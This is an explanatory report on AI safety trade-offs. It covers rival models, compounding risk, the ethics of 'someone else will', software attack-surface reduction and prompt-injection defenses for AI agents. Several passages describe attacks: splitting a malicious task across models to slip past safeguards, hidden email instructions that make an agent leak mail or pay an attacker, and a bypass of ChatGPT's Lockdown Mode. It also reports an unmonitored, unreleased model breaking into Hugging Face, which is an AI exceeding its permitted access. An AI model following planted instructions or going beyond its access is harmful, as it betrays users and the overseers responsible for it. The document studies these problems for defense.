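They question whether misusers know which models would help them most. Developers don't always publish what their models can do, and a misuser may choose a famous model over an obscure one that would help more. Misusers can more easily learn what a model can do when public testers have examined it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Professional attackers probably read the testers' reports, but someone who tries fraud on impulse probably doesn't. OpenAI's exception creates another difficulty because the announcement it requires would tell misusers about two less guarded models.

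Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a hosted model to an open-weight one can take computing power and technical skill. Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers reduce these requirements, though they can also monitor what the customers do. If many misusers don't know about the alternative or won't make the effort to switch, the switching share is well below 1, and the safeguards on the popular model are still preventing harm.

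The last condition is the least likely to hold. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that attackers can divide a task between models. A capable model with good safeguards does the difficult parts that look innocent, and a weaker model without safeguards does the openly malicious parts. Two models without safeguards can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose an attack has two stages. One model succeeds at the first stage 90% of the time and at the second 20% of the time, and the other model has these rates reversed. Either model alone completes the attack 18% of the time, but an attacker who uses the better model for each stage succeeds 81% of the time. A company that loosened its model's safeguards because another model had the same overall score would make the attack much easier.

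These ratings are judgements, not measurements of real misusers. The conditions are most plausible for a skilled attacker who needs only one model, and least plausible for the opportunists who matter so much in Commey's simulation. Defenders of open image generators who say it is too late to contain the technology rely on the same conditions. Strict safeguards also have drawbacks, such as the refusals student defenders met in the competition described earlier. A company could therefore have good reasons to loosen a particular filter even though some misuse would follow, but it could not claim that the change adds no risk.

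### Accidents, small increases and the lowest standard

The argument from substitutes does not apply to accidents, because nobody seeks them out. Suppose that assistants with weak safeguards give dangerous medical advice to one user in 100,000 each year, and those with strong safeguards to one in a million. A careless company with 10 million users causes 100 cases a year, and a careful one with 50 million users causes 50. If the careful company weakens its safeguards to match, it exposes its 50 million users to a risk they did not already face from the rival. Its own cases rise to 500, and the total rises from 150 to 600.

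Each additional risky AI system also makes a loss of control more likely. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. A second model like it would roughly double the chance, and several escaped systems might share code or strategies.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can also compound. If ten companies each in turn raise total risk by 5%, and each judges 5% to be acceptable, the total rises by 63%. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. A standard can also collapse quickly if one company abandons a safeguard, a second lowers its own to just above that level, and a third cites both to justify lowering its own. Each follower may obey a rule like OpenAI's and stay more protective than the company it cites, yet all of them end up near the least careful company's level.

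### Whether restraint spreads

These dynamics depend on companies copying one another, and companies can copy caution too. Anthropic says that its first policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months, and that the ideas later informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those companies and governments might have acted anyway. Anthropic also says it had hoped that models crossing danger thresholds would create agreement about the risks, but that the tests were too ambiguous to persuade outsiders.

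A retreat from safety commitments can also spread from one developer to others. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but still prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. On either view, an estimate of what restraint achieves is incomplete if it assumes that rivals won't change their behaviour in response.

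Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. A promise to slow down if others do is then worth little, because each side gains by breaking it. But if a company would prefer to slow down as long as its rivals did the same, the main problem is trust, and Anthropic's conditional commitments make sense. Which description fits depends partly on how much of the harm falls on the company itself. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the industry might have to pace its development.

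Safeguards put a careful company at some disadvantage. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, which a rival could avoid. OpenAI's August pause also did not prompt its main competitor, Anthropic, to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Anthropic's decision is weak evidence that pauses never spread, since Anthropic may have been right about its own models and OpenAI's concerns were partly specific to OpenAI's systems.

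OpenAI then turned to collective rules. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI argued shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind, and said that a further pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". The proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, a company still cannot be confident that others will slow down when it does.

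### "If I don't, someone else will"

The argument from rivals also has a moral form, which is much older than AI. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), using cases such as a scientist who considers a job developing chemical weapons. He doubted that the wish to keep one's own hands clean was a good enough reason to refuse if refusing really would change nothing. But he thought such cases were rarer than people claim, partly because one person's choice influences what others do.

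Glover also discussed the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. On their next raid, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover answered that each bandit has caused a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one whole lunch. The same answer applies to ten companies that each call their own 5% acceptable.

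Some harms would happen in full even if one person held back. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined two people who shoot a victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Judging each person only by the difference they made would clear both. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm. Meta's framework of February 2025 raises a similar problem. It defines a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model", so if two models were equally dangerous, neither might count as critical. Some courts have rejected such reasoning. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable, although no single mine could have prevented the illness.

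Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), proposed that people who don't know whether their act will change the outcome should weigh the chance that it will. Julia Nefsky replied that in some cases no single act could change it, and argued in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) that an act can still help bring about a result. For AI releases, Kagan's method is often enough, because a withheld model is rarely certain to be replaced at once by an exact equivalent. If there is an 80% chance that a rival will release an equivalent model in six months, and no chance of an earlier substitute, withholding delays the capability by at least six months and has a 20% chance of delaying it longer.

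The excuse is more persuasive when the replacement would be worse. In Bernard Williams's 1973 example, a chemist named George can turn down a job in weapons research, but it will then go to someone who will pursue the work more zealously. Anthropic's case against pausing alone has the same structure, with careless developers in place of the zealous chemist. Williams denied that the consequences settle what George should do, because people are specially responsible for their own actions. A developer persuaded by Williams or Parfit might refuse to release a dangerous model even if total harm stayed the same. Their arguments concern the developer's responsibility and are not evidence that withholding makes the world safer.

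### The case against delaying public release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the blog AI Futures Notes from about June 2026, argues that delaying a model's public release can make the world less safe if the developer keeps using the model internally. By then, Anthropic had been using Claude Mythos internally for four months without releasing it publicly. The post mainly warns that a company could use such a model to build a more powerful successor while outsiders saw only older systems. If the successor had dangerous goals, or served only a few people, a careful check before public release might come too late.

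The post's conclusion about misuse depends on the timescale. It accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse for weeks or months. Over roughly one to five years the effect is less clear, because public use reveals what a model can do and lets a wider range of defenders prepare. Earlier delays might leave people less ready for a much stronger model if they had seen nothing like it. The post calls delay "likely but not conclusively bad" over the longer term. It also says release has drawbacks, the largest being that rivals could use the model in their own research or train copies on its answers.

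The best reply is that a delay need not cause sudden jumps or leave defenders unprepared. If a developer releases every model six months late, the public gets the same series of improvements six months later. The jumps grow only if the developer skips models or changes the delay, although the gap between internal and public systems does widen when progress speeds up. The developer can also give selected defenders access during the delay so they can prepare. The post predicts that limited access will miss most of the benefits of public release, but this underestimates its value for software flaws, where a few maintainers can fix a program for millions of people who never use the model. Limited access helps much less against voice fraud, which has no comparable fix.

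Both sides are arguing about long-term effects without measurements. Even if delay raised the risk of misuse in later years, a developer would have to weigh that against harm it could prevent now. The post's judgement that Mythos-level models pose little catastrophic risk also does not cover ordinary fraud or intrusion.

The point about internal use is harder to answer. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Withholding the model from the public could not have prevented the breach, but better containment or slower development might have. The post therefore recommends that a developer who delays release also slow development and internal use.

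## What removing features does for software security

Software engineers have studied for decades whether a system becomes safer for the people who run it when it can do less. This is a narrower question than the dispute over rivals, which is about total harm in the world. They reason that an attacker cannot exploit code that is not there. In 2013, a flaw in one function of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, let ordinary users take control of a computer. According to *A Reliable and Practical Approach to Kernel Attack Surface Reduction* (2018), the Apache web server never called that function in normal operation, so a company that only hosted websites could have removed it without losing anything.

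Rarely used code may also have more flaws. Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues (2013) point out in *Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring* that developers mostly fix the faults that users report, so faults last longest in features that few people use. Attackers also look for flaws there. In a talk published by the software news site InfoQ, a vulnerability researcher said that many of the flaws her field finds are in code that brings users no benefit.

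Attackers can sometimes exploit a feature that has been switched off if its code has not been removed. *Less is More* (Amin Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis, 2019) describes a donations plugin for the blogging software WordPress that attackers could exploit even on sites whose owners had disabled it, because the plugin's code was still on the server and requests sent directly to it still worked.

### Measuring an attack surface

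Howard, Pincus and Wing (2003), in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed comparing versions of a system by counting the opportunities for attack instead of the known bugs. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing developed this idea into a formal metric in *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011). They consider three kinds of resource that an attacker can use:

- Methods are the functions that take in data from outside or send data out.
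- Channels are the connections through which an attacker reaches the system, such as a network connection.
- Data items are stored objects, such as files and cookies, that carry data between the attacker and the system.

The analyst gives each resource two ratings, one for the damage an attacker could do with it and one for the effort the attacker needs to reach it. For a method, the damage rating depends on the privileges with which it runs, and the effort rating on the access rights a caller must have. Dividing damage by effort gives the resource's contribution. The attack surface is the set of three totals:

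(Σ damage/effort for methods, Σ damage/effort for channels, Σ damage/effort for data items)

Suppose an office runs a small photo-sharing server. The analyst rates the damage from a method at 2 if the method runs with ordinary privileges and 6 if it has full control of the machine. Effort is 1 if anyone can reach the resource, 2 if the attacker needs a user account and 3 if the attacker needs an administrator's account.

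| Resource | Kind | Damage | Effort | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in | Method | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Upload a photo | Method | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Convert a photo to another format | Method | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Change settings | Method | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Web connection | Channel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Old file-transfer connection | Channel | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Stored photos | Data item | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Settings file | Data item | 6 | 3 | 2 |

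The attack surface is (8, 3, 3). If the office removes the format converter and the old file-transfer connection, it falls to (5, 1, 3). The number of methods falls by only a quarter, but their total contribution falls by 37.5%, from 8 to 5, because the converter has full control of the machine and any user can reach it. Keeping the converter but running it with ordinary privileges would lower the methods total to 6, which is two-thirds of that reduction.

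These numbers depend on the analyst's judgement. If full control had a damage rating of 4 instead of 6, removing the converter would reduce the total for methods by about 32%. The metric also cannot always rank two systems, because one may have a lower total for methods but a higher total for channels.

The metric also doesn't measure how many flaws the code contains, so a carefully written converter counts as much as a careless one with the same privileges. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) warns that uninstalling security software reduces the attack surface without necessarily improving security. The survey also discusses counting only the parts that attackers have used. That works for analysing past incidents, but attackers may use other parts in future.

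Researchers still use the approach. *Measuring Security in 5G and Future Networks* (2025) applies it to mobile phone networks, with each radio cell as an entry point and the radio protocols as channels. The calculation can include the share of phones in a cell that might be hostile, so a network can become more exposed without any change to its software.

### Tailoring the Linux kernel

Companies that distribute Linux do not know what each customer will use it for, so they enable as many features as they can. By 2013 the kernel had more than 11,000 configuration options, far too many for most administrators to set by hand. Kurmus and colleagues automated the process by running a computer under its usual workload, recording which parts of the kernel it used, and building a new kernel with only the options those parts needed. They tried this on a web server and on a workstation that shared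 files over a network.

To measure the improvement, they started from the functions an attacker could call directly and traced every function reachable from those. They stopped at any function that checks for privileges the attacker lacks. The attack surface is then the sum of a score μ over all the reachable functions:

AS = Σ μ(f)

The score can be a function's lines of code, its complexity, or 1 if the function had a reported vulnerability in the previous seven years and 0 otherwise. Suppose an attacker can call function A (100 lines), which calls B (300 lines) and C (50 lines). C checks for administrator rights before it calls D (600 lines). For an attacker without those rights, the attack surface is the 400 lines in A and B. Deleting D would shrink the program by 57% but would not change that attack surface.

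The researchers considered both an attacker who could reach any part of the running kernel and one who had broken into an unprivileged program and was trying to gain more access. Across the real-world server uses, tailoring reduced the attack surface by about 50% to 85% without slowing the computers down or making them unstable. It could not introduce new flaws into the kernel's source code because it changed only the settings.

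One remaining flaw may be enough for a break-in, so an 85% smaller attack surface may not lead to 85% fewer break-ins. Past vulnerabilities are also an imperfect guide to risk because, as Kurmus and colleagues note, people search some parts of a program for flaws much more thoroughly than others. A function with many past flaws may be badly written, or it may now be among the best checked.

### Disabling browser features

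The owner of a web server knows what the server is for, but a browser has to work with millions of websites its maker has never seen. In *Most Websites Don't Need to Vibrate* (2017), Snyder, Taylor and Kanich proposed weighing each browser feature's benefit against its security risk. They examined 74 web standards in Firefox, each a group of functions that websites can use, such as making a phone vibrate. To estimate a standard's benefit, they disabled it and had people check whether websites still worked. To estimate its risk, they counted past vulnerabilities in its code, attacks described in academic research, and lines of code that no other standard needed.

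Blocking 15 of the 74 standards avoided the code involved in 52% of past vulnerabilities, and 94.7% of the tested websites still worked. Snyder told UIC Today, in *Bloated browser functionality presents unnecessary security, privacy risks*, that legitimate websites rarely used low-level graphics calculations but malicious ones could exploit them. Functions that measured the light in a room or timed operations very precisely also had too little benefit to justify their risk.

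The remaining 5.3% is about one website in 19, which may matter more than it appears to, because a person whose bank's website stops working may turn the protection off or change browsers. Snyder and colleagues therefore built a browser extension that could allow a feature on trusted websites and block it on others, much as an AI developer can give a capability only to vetted users. W3C, the organisation that sets web standards, now uses its *Self-Review Questionnaire* to ask designers of new browser features, before release, whether the benefits to the user outweigh the risks.

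### Removing unused code from web applications

Amin Azad and colleagues tested whether removing unused code, or debloating, would have eliminated known vulnerabilities in four widely used applications: phpMyAdmin for managing databases, MediaWiki for wikis, WordPress for blogs and Magento for online shops. To find out which code was in use, they turned 46 online tutorials into 302 automated tests. They also ran programs that followed links, clicked at random and tried common attacks.

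They then removed the code that had not run. One version of the procedure deleted only whole files, and the other also deleted individual functions. On average, deleting files reduced the code by 33.1% and deleting functions reduced it by 46.8%. The effect on known vulnerabilities varied much more:

| Application | Vulnerabilities examined | Removed by deleting files | Removed by deleting functions |
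|---|---|---|---|
| phpMyAdmin | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| MediaWiki | 21 | 8 | 10 |
| WordPress | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Magento | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 69 | 13 | 27 |

Deleting functions removed 39% of the vulnerabilities overall, but only 10% in WordPress. Most of the WordPress flaws were in features that nearly every site needs, such as logging in and handling posts and comments. The three cryptographic flaws in the study also remained. One affected how phpMyAdmin encrypts cookies, which every page of the application uses.

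The amount of code removed poorly predicted the number of vulnerabilities removed. Deleting files eliminated 64.5% of the code in one version of Magento, but only one of the eight Magento vulnerabilities. Some of the deleted files were tests that an attacker could not normally reach. *Minimalist* (Jahanshahi, Amin Azad and colleagues, 2023) later removed 38% of known vulnerabilities from four web applications while cutting their code by 18%.

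The 2019 team also tried eight working attacks on the reduced applications, and four failed. This is better evidence than a count of deleted lines, though eight attacks are few. The researchers acknowledge that real users might need functions that their tests never used. *AnimateDead* (Amin Azad, Jahanshahi and colleagues, 2023) reduced this problem by analysing what users could do from selected starting points, instead of relying on a record of what they had done.

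### When removal breaks programs or helps attackers

Removing code can also give attackers new code fragments to use. Modern computers make it hard for attackers to run code they have inserted into a program's memory, so they often string together short fragments of the program's own code, known as gadgets. Several developers of debloating tools had cited a fall in the number of gadgets as evidence of better security. Brown and Pande (2019), in *Is Less Really More?*, showed that this number can be misleading.

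When a programmer deletes some source code, the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, may arrange the rest differently and create gadgets that the original program did not contain. On common processors, an attacker can also start execution in the middle of an instruction, so that the processor reads the same bytes as different instructions, which provide more gadgets.

Brown and Pande used two tools to make 21 reduced versions of 13 programs. Every version had fewer gadgets than the original. But at least about a third of the gadgets in each version were new, and in roughly half of the versions most were new. In four cases, the new gadgets let an attacker perform kinds of operation that the original gadgets did not allow. With libcurl, a library for transferring data, the most aggressive removal cut the number of gadgets by 40%. Yet the gadgets in that version covered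 ten of the eleven kinds of operation needed for a practical attack, up from nine in the original.

The researchers could correct some of these side effects by removing less. For another version of libcurl, they put back the code for two families of protocols, which reversed most of the harm but added one gadget of a different type. None of the nine small utility programs gained new kinds of operation. Gadgets also matter only to attackers who have already found a flaw that lets them take control. In the web applications, deleting functions removed all six of the known gadget chains that Amin Azad and colleagues checked, because those chains relied on whole components that were deleted.

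A larger problem is that debloating tools often break programs. In *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023), Brown, Meily and colleagues tested ten tools on 20 programs. On the programs of medium and high complexity, only 22% of attempts produced a program that passed a performance test. The team then checked the behaviour of 90 reduced programs that had passed against the originals. They found errors or crashes in 25, and another 39 still had features that the tools should have removed. Only 26, or 13% of all attempts, were sound.

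Success depended on what the tools had to remove. They succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts to remove library code that the program never calls, but in only six attempts to remove features that some users want and others don't. Five of those six were on simple programs. The researchers had little reason to exaggerate these failures, since they had developed two of the tools, one of which produced no working programs.

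The security benefits were mostly small as well. In 109 of 136 reduced programs, no gadget stayed in its original place, so an attack that relied on the original locations would fail, though an attacker could still write a new one. Brown and colleagues found that other measures of how easily an attacker could reuse the program's code improved marginally at best and sometimes got worse.

They also object to counting known vulnerabilities, as Amin Azad and colleagues did. An operator who knows about a flaw can usually install a fix, which is easier and less risky than removing the feature. Removal is most useful against flaws that nobody has found, but it works only if they are in code the operator doesn't need. The objection is right about known flaws. Past flaws can still suggest where unknown ones may be, but the range from 10% in WordPress to 60% in phpMyAdmin is so wide that an average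 is a poor guide to the next application.

The Linux study had better results partly because the kernel's developers designed its options so that people could leave them out. Debloating tools have to separate code that its developers expected to stay together. A feature is therefore easier to remove safely if its developer planned for its removal from the start.

### What carries over to AI

An AI product may also have features that hardly anyone uses, such as support for an obsolete file format or a connection to a service that few customers have. The developer can remove these with little loss, even if its rivals keep them. But many people usually want the capabilities that developers withhold for fear of misuse. Voice cloning, for example, is useful to film studios and people who have lost their speech, as well as to fraudsters. Removing it is more like removing the comments feature from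 WordPress than removing an unused kernel function.

Developers could adapt the browser researchers' method to measure what users lose when a feature is removed. For example, they could disable a feature for a sample of users, record how many of their tasks fail, and compare those failures with past incidents involving the feature. But this test would miss people who stopped using the product.

Counting entry points is even less informative for AI than for ordinary software. A chatbot may have a single text box, but people can type an unlimited variety of requests into it, including many its developer never imagined. The damage rating in Manadhata and Wing's metric is more useful. An attacker who hijacks a chatbot with no tools can make it produce bad text, while one who hijacks an agent with access to a company's payments can steal money. Reducing this potential damage is the main security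 reason to limit an agent's tools.

It is also harder to tell whether a language model has lost a capability. A programmer can find and delete the lines of code that convert a photo, but a model's skills do not come in separate functions. Restricting the product may leave another route open, as with the disabled donations plugin. For instance, a chatbot that cannot output images may still draw a simple picture by writing code.

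### Protecting a system and preventing misuse

In all of these software studies, the attacker's target is the system that lost the feature. If the office's photo server has no format converter, a thief who wants the photos cannot get them by attacking another company's converter, though the thief may find a different flaw in the same server. But a voice-cloning fraudster can use any company's program, because the victim need not be a customer of the company that removed the feature.

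Removing one feature can both protect a company from attackers and prevent misuse. Suppose a company's AI assistant can send email. Without that tool, an attacker who hijacks the assistant cannot make it email the company's files to a stranger. This protection does not depend on what other developers offer, provided the company doesn't switch to a less secure assistant. Removing the tool also stops spammers from sending messages through the assistant, but they have many other ways to send email, so the total amount of spam may hardly change.

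Measurements of break-ins on one system do not show the total number of victims. An attacker who wants a particular company's files has to defeat that company's defences, but one who will accept any vulnerable server can move on to an operator who has not removed the feature. Attackers can also change their methods, as some did after Microsoft blocked macros in Office files from the internet. If a software maker issued an update removing a vulnerable feature from every copy, attackers would have fewer targets, but they could still attack owners who had not installed it.

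## Limiting an AI system's tools and input types

An AI agent is a language model that can operate tools, such as an email account. The software around the model gives it the user's request and a list of tools, runs the tool the model selects, adds the result to the conversation and repeats until the model gives a final answer. The user's request and the contents of a stranger's email both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the stranger's. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in material the agent will read. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this prompt injection.

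Most of the software flaws in the previous section were mistakes that a programmer could correct, but prompt injection needs no such mistake because it uses the agent's ordinary abilities. An attacker may place instructions in anything the agent can read and use them to misuse anything it can do. Anthropic says that for browser agents, every webpage, embedded document and advertisement is a possible source of malicious instructions, and that attackers can exploit an agent's ability to fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

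### An email assistant with and without permission to send

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's unread email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the user's private correspondence to a stranger. If the assistant can send email and follows the instruction, the stranger may have the correspondence before the user reads the summary. An assistant without permission to send email, like the one in the previous section's example, cannot leak the correspondence this way, but the user has to send every reply by hand.

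The attacker keeps some influence even then. The assistant could give the user a false summary or, if it can delete messages, hide a warning sent by the user's bank. The damage depends on what the assistant is allowed to read, change and send.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a guideline. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
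- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision. The email assistant could satisfy the rule by reading messages only from trusted senders, by working without private data, or by sending messages only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft.

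These options leave some risk. A criminal may have taken over a trusted sender's account. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even an email to a colleague can do harm, for instance by asking the colleague to ignore a security alert. People who check many drafts get tired and approve bad ones. Meta warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's ordinary mistakes.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that restrict an agent in more specific ways. In one, the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads any untrusted text. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to a manager, it plans to read the calendar and then email the manager's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add another action to the plan, but it can change what the email says. Another design uses one model to control the tools without seeing the emails, and a second model, which has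 no tools, to read them. An attacker could still tamper with a reply that the second model drafts.

### Giving an agent only the tools it needs

In security engineering, least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) tested this approach on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks such as paying a bill or summarising a chat channel. AgentDojo plants an attacker's instruction in the data the agent's tools return, then scores whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

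Alhindi ran the agent on seL4, a small operating-system core that checks every tool call against a fixed list of permissions. In one condition the agent could use every function, and in the other it could use only the functions in the benchmark's own solution to the task. Both conditions gave the model the same list of functions, so only the permissions differed. Restricting the permissions cut the attack success rate from 48% to 7% across 249 cases, each run three times.

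The restriction's effect on useful work is less certain. Without an attack, the unrestricted agent completed 68% of tasks and the restricted one 58%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, the test could easily have missed a real loss of that size. During attacks, the rates were 46% and 43%.

Every attack that still succeeded used only functions that the user's task required. In about half of them, the agent had permission to send money because it had a bill to pay, and it paid the attacker. Alhindi also simulated an attacker who completely controlled the agent's code, and the restrictions blocked 73% of those attacks. These are best-case results because the permissions matched each task exactly. A company that sets permissions before it knows what users will ask for would have to grant more of them.

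One remedy is to check the details of each action as well as which tool it uses. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes two systems that limit individual tool calls and reports that no attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against either. Agents under attack completed about 59% of banking tasks and 87% to 89% of tasks involving email, calendars and files.

### Controlling where data can go

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, extends the two-model approach. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to fulfil it. A second model processes untrusted text but has no tools. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from and can apply rules such as refusing a payment if the recipient's details came from an email.

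Strict control of this kind can stop nearly every attack in a benchmark, but it also blocks legitimate work. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL cut completed tasks from 61.9% to 30.9%. They had reduced the number of times the planning model could retry, but estimate that the original setting would have given only about 35%. *SPA* (2026) added data tracking to an agent that already planned before acting. The tracking reduced successful attacks from four of 949 to none, but completed tasks fell from 53% to 29%. In most of the failures, the software had refused to let untrusted data influence a sensitive action. Many ordinary requests, such as paying the amount printed on a bill, require using untrusted data in this way.

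Hu and colleagues also tested complete separation on software repair. The agent that could edit the code received nothing from the bug report, because a stranger might have written it, and it fixed no bugs. Their design lets a second agent read the report and pass on hints of up to 100 characters. This restored the agent's success rate and stopped all standard attacks. Attacks tailored to the design succeeded in 4.7% of cases, and the agent cost about twice as much to run. *AgentSys* (2026) also retained most of the benefit with few drawbacks by keeping the details of subtasks out of the main agent's memory.

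| Restriction | Test | Successful attacks, before and after | Tasks completed without an attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the functions needed (Alhindi) | AgentDojo | 48% → 7% | 68% → 58% |
| CaMeL (Hu and colleagues) | AgentDojo | 41.5% → 0% | 61.9% → 30.9% |
| Data tracking added to planning (*SPA*) | AgentDojo | 0.4% → 0% | 53% → 29% |
| Subtask details kept apart (*AgentSys*) | AgentDojo | 30.7% → 0.8% | 63.5% → 64.4% |
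| Complete separation (Hu and colleagues) | Software repair | 97% → 0% | 61.2% → 0% |
| Short hints only (Hu and colleagues) | Software repair | 97% → 0% | 61.2% → 62.5% |

The rows come from tests with different models and settings, so they can't be used to rank the designs. Most of the attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can study a defence and adapt.

### Stronger models and smaller gains

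The newest models resist prompt injection much better than those in most of these experiments. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents work together. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and 0% against GPT-5.5. CaMeL reduced the average success rate across the five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. But on a separate set of professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

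For those two models, CaMeL prevented very few of the attacks tested and still had substantial drawbacks. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's score as evidence of general immunity, because stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in other tests. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) found average success rates of 79% and 91% for carefully crafted attacks on two kinds of agent. More capable models tended to do worse, possibly because they follow complex instructions better. The study included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are older than the models that did best in the other tests.

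The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 2% of cases within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. At a 2% success rate, an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 10,000 users would get 200 agents to follow the attacker's instructions. The harm to each of those 200 users would depend on their agent's permissions.

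### Restricting what an agent reads

An agent with few permissions can still pass an attacker's text to one with more. Alhindi built a simulated accounts office with five agents, each of which satisfied the Rule of Two on its own. One agent read suppliers' emails but could not change anything, and it passed text to others, which could see private records and change bank details. In 40 runs with a malicious email from a supplier's usual address, the planted instruction reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and that agent changed the supplier's account details seven times.

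Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the instruction never reached any agent. This works for invoices because the office needs only a few fixed facts, but an assistant that summarises a customer's complaint needs the customer's own words.

Attackers can also put instructions in images and sound, but it is hard to measure how much risk these inputs add on their own. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, attacks had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Agents that operate a screen usually work from pictures of it,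 so image input may have contributed. But the two environments also allowed different actions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to images. A controlled test would give the same agent the same instruction once as text and once as an image.

OpenAI made a comparison closer to this for speech when it released GPT-4o in 2024. It converted written test requests into synthetic speech and found that the model avoided unsafe answers almost as often as with text. The test covered harmful requests from users, not instructions planted by third parties, and synthetic speech is clearer than many real recordings.

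Adding a modality can also weaken a safeguard that relies on human review. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that users can review an assistant's proposed actions fairly easily on a desktop screen but much less easily through a voice interface. A developer could let users dictate emails but still require them to approve the final text on a screen.

Developers can also release a modality but block its riskiest uses. OpenAI limited GPT-4o's speech to a few preset voices, so users could talk to the model but could not make it imitate a particular person. It also trained its image-reading models to refuse to identify people from their faces, although they could still describe a photograph. Legitimate users lose less than they would if the company withheld speech or image input altogether. But these restrictions mainly prevent misuse by users, who can turn to a voice-cloning program or a face-search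 website instead, so the risk may still move elsewhere.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a restriction that users can turn on. OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. It turns off or limits features that connect ChatGPT to the outside world, including agent mode, file downloads, live connections to other services and images in answers. Web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network.

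Like the email assistant without permission to send, Lockdown Mode does not stop the model from reading malicious instructions. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that the mode closes routes by which data could leave, but injections can still happen. The restriction also depends on the software that enforces it. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that Check Point researchers had found a way around the mode and that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

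### When users choose a less restricted agent

As with the software in the previous section, people who keep using the restricted agent are little affected if some attackers turn to users of other agents. The risk returns when people switch to another agent, and someone whose assistant now completes half as many tasks has an obvious reason to switch. They may not even have to change companies. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks* notes that users can turn the mode off for a single conversation, and that it does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

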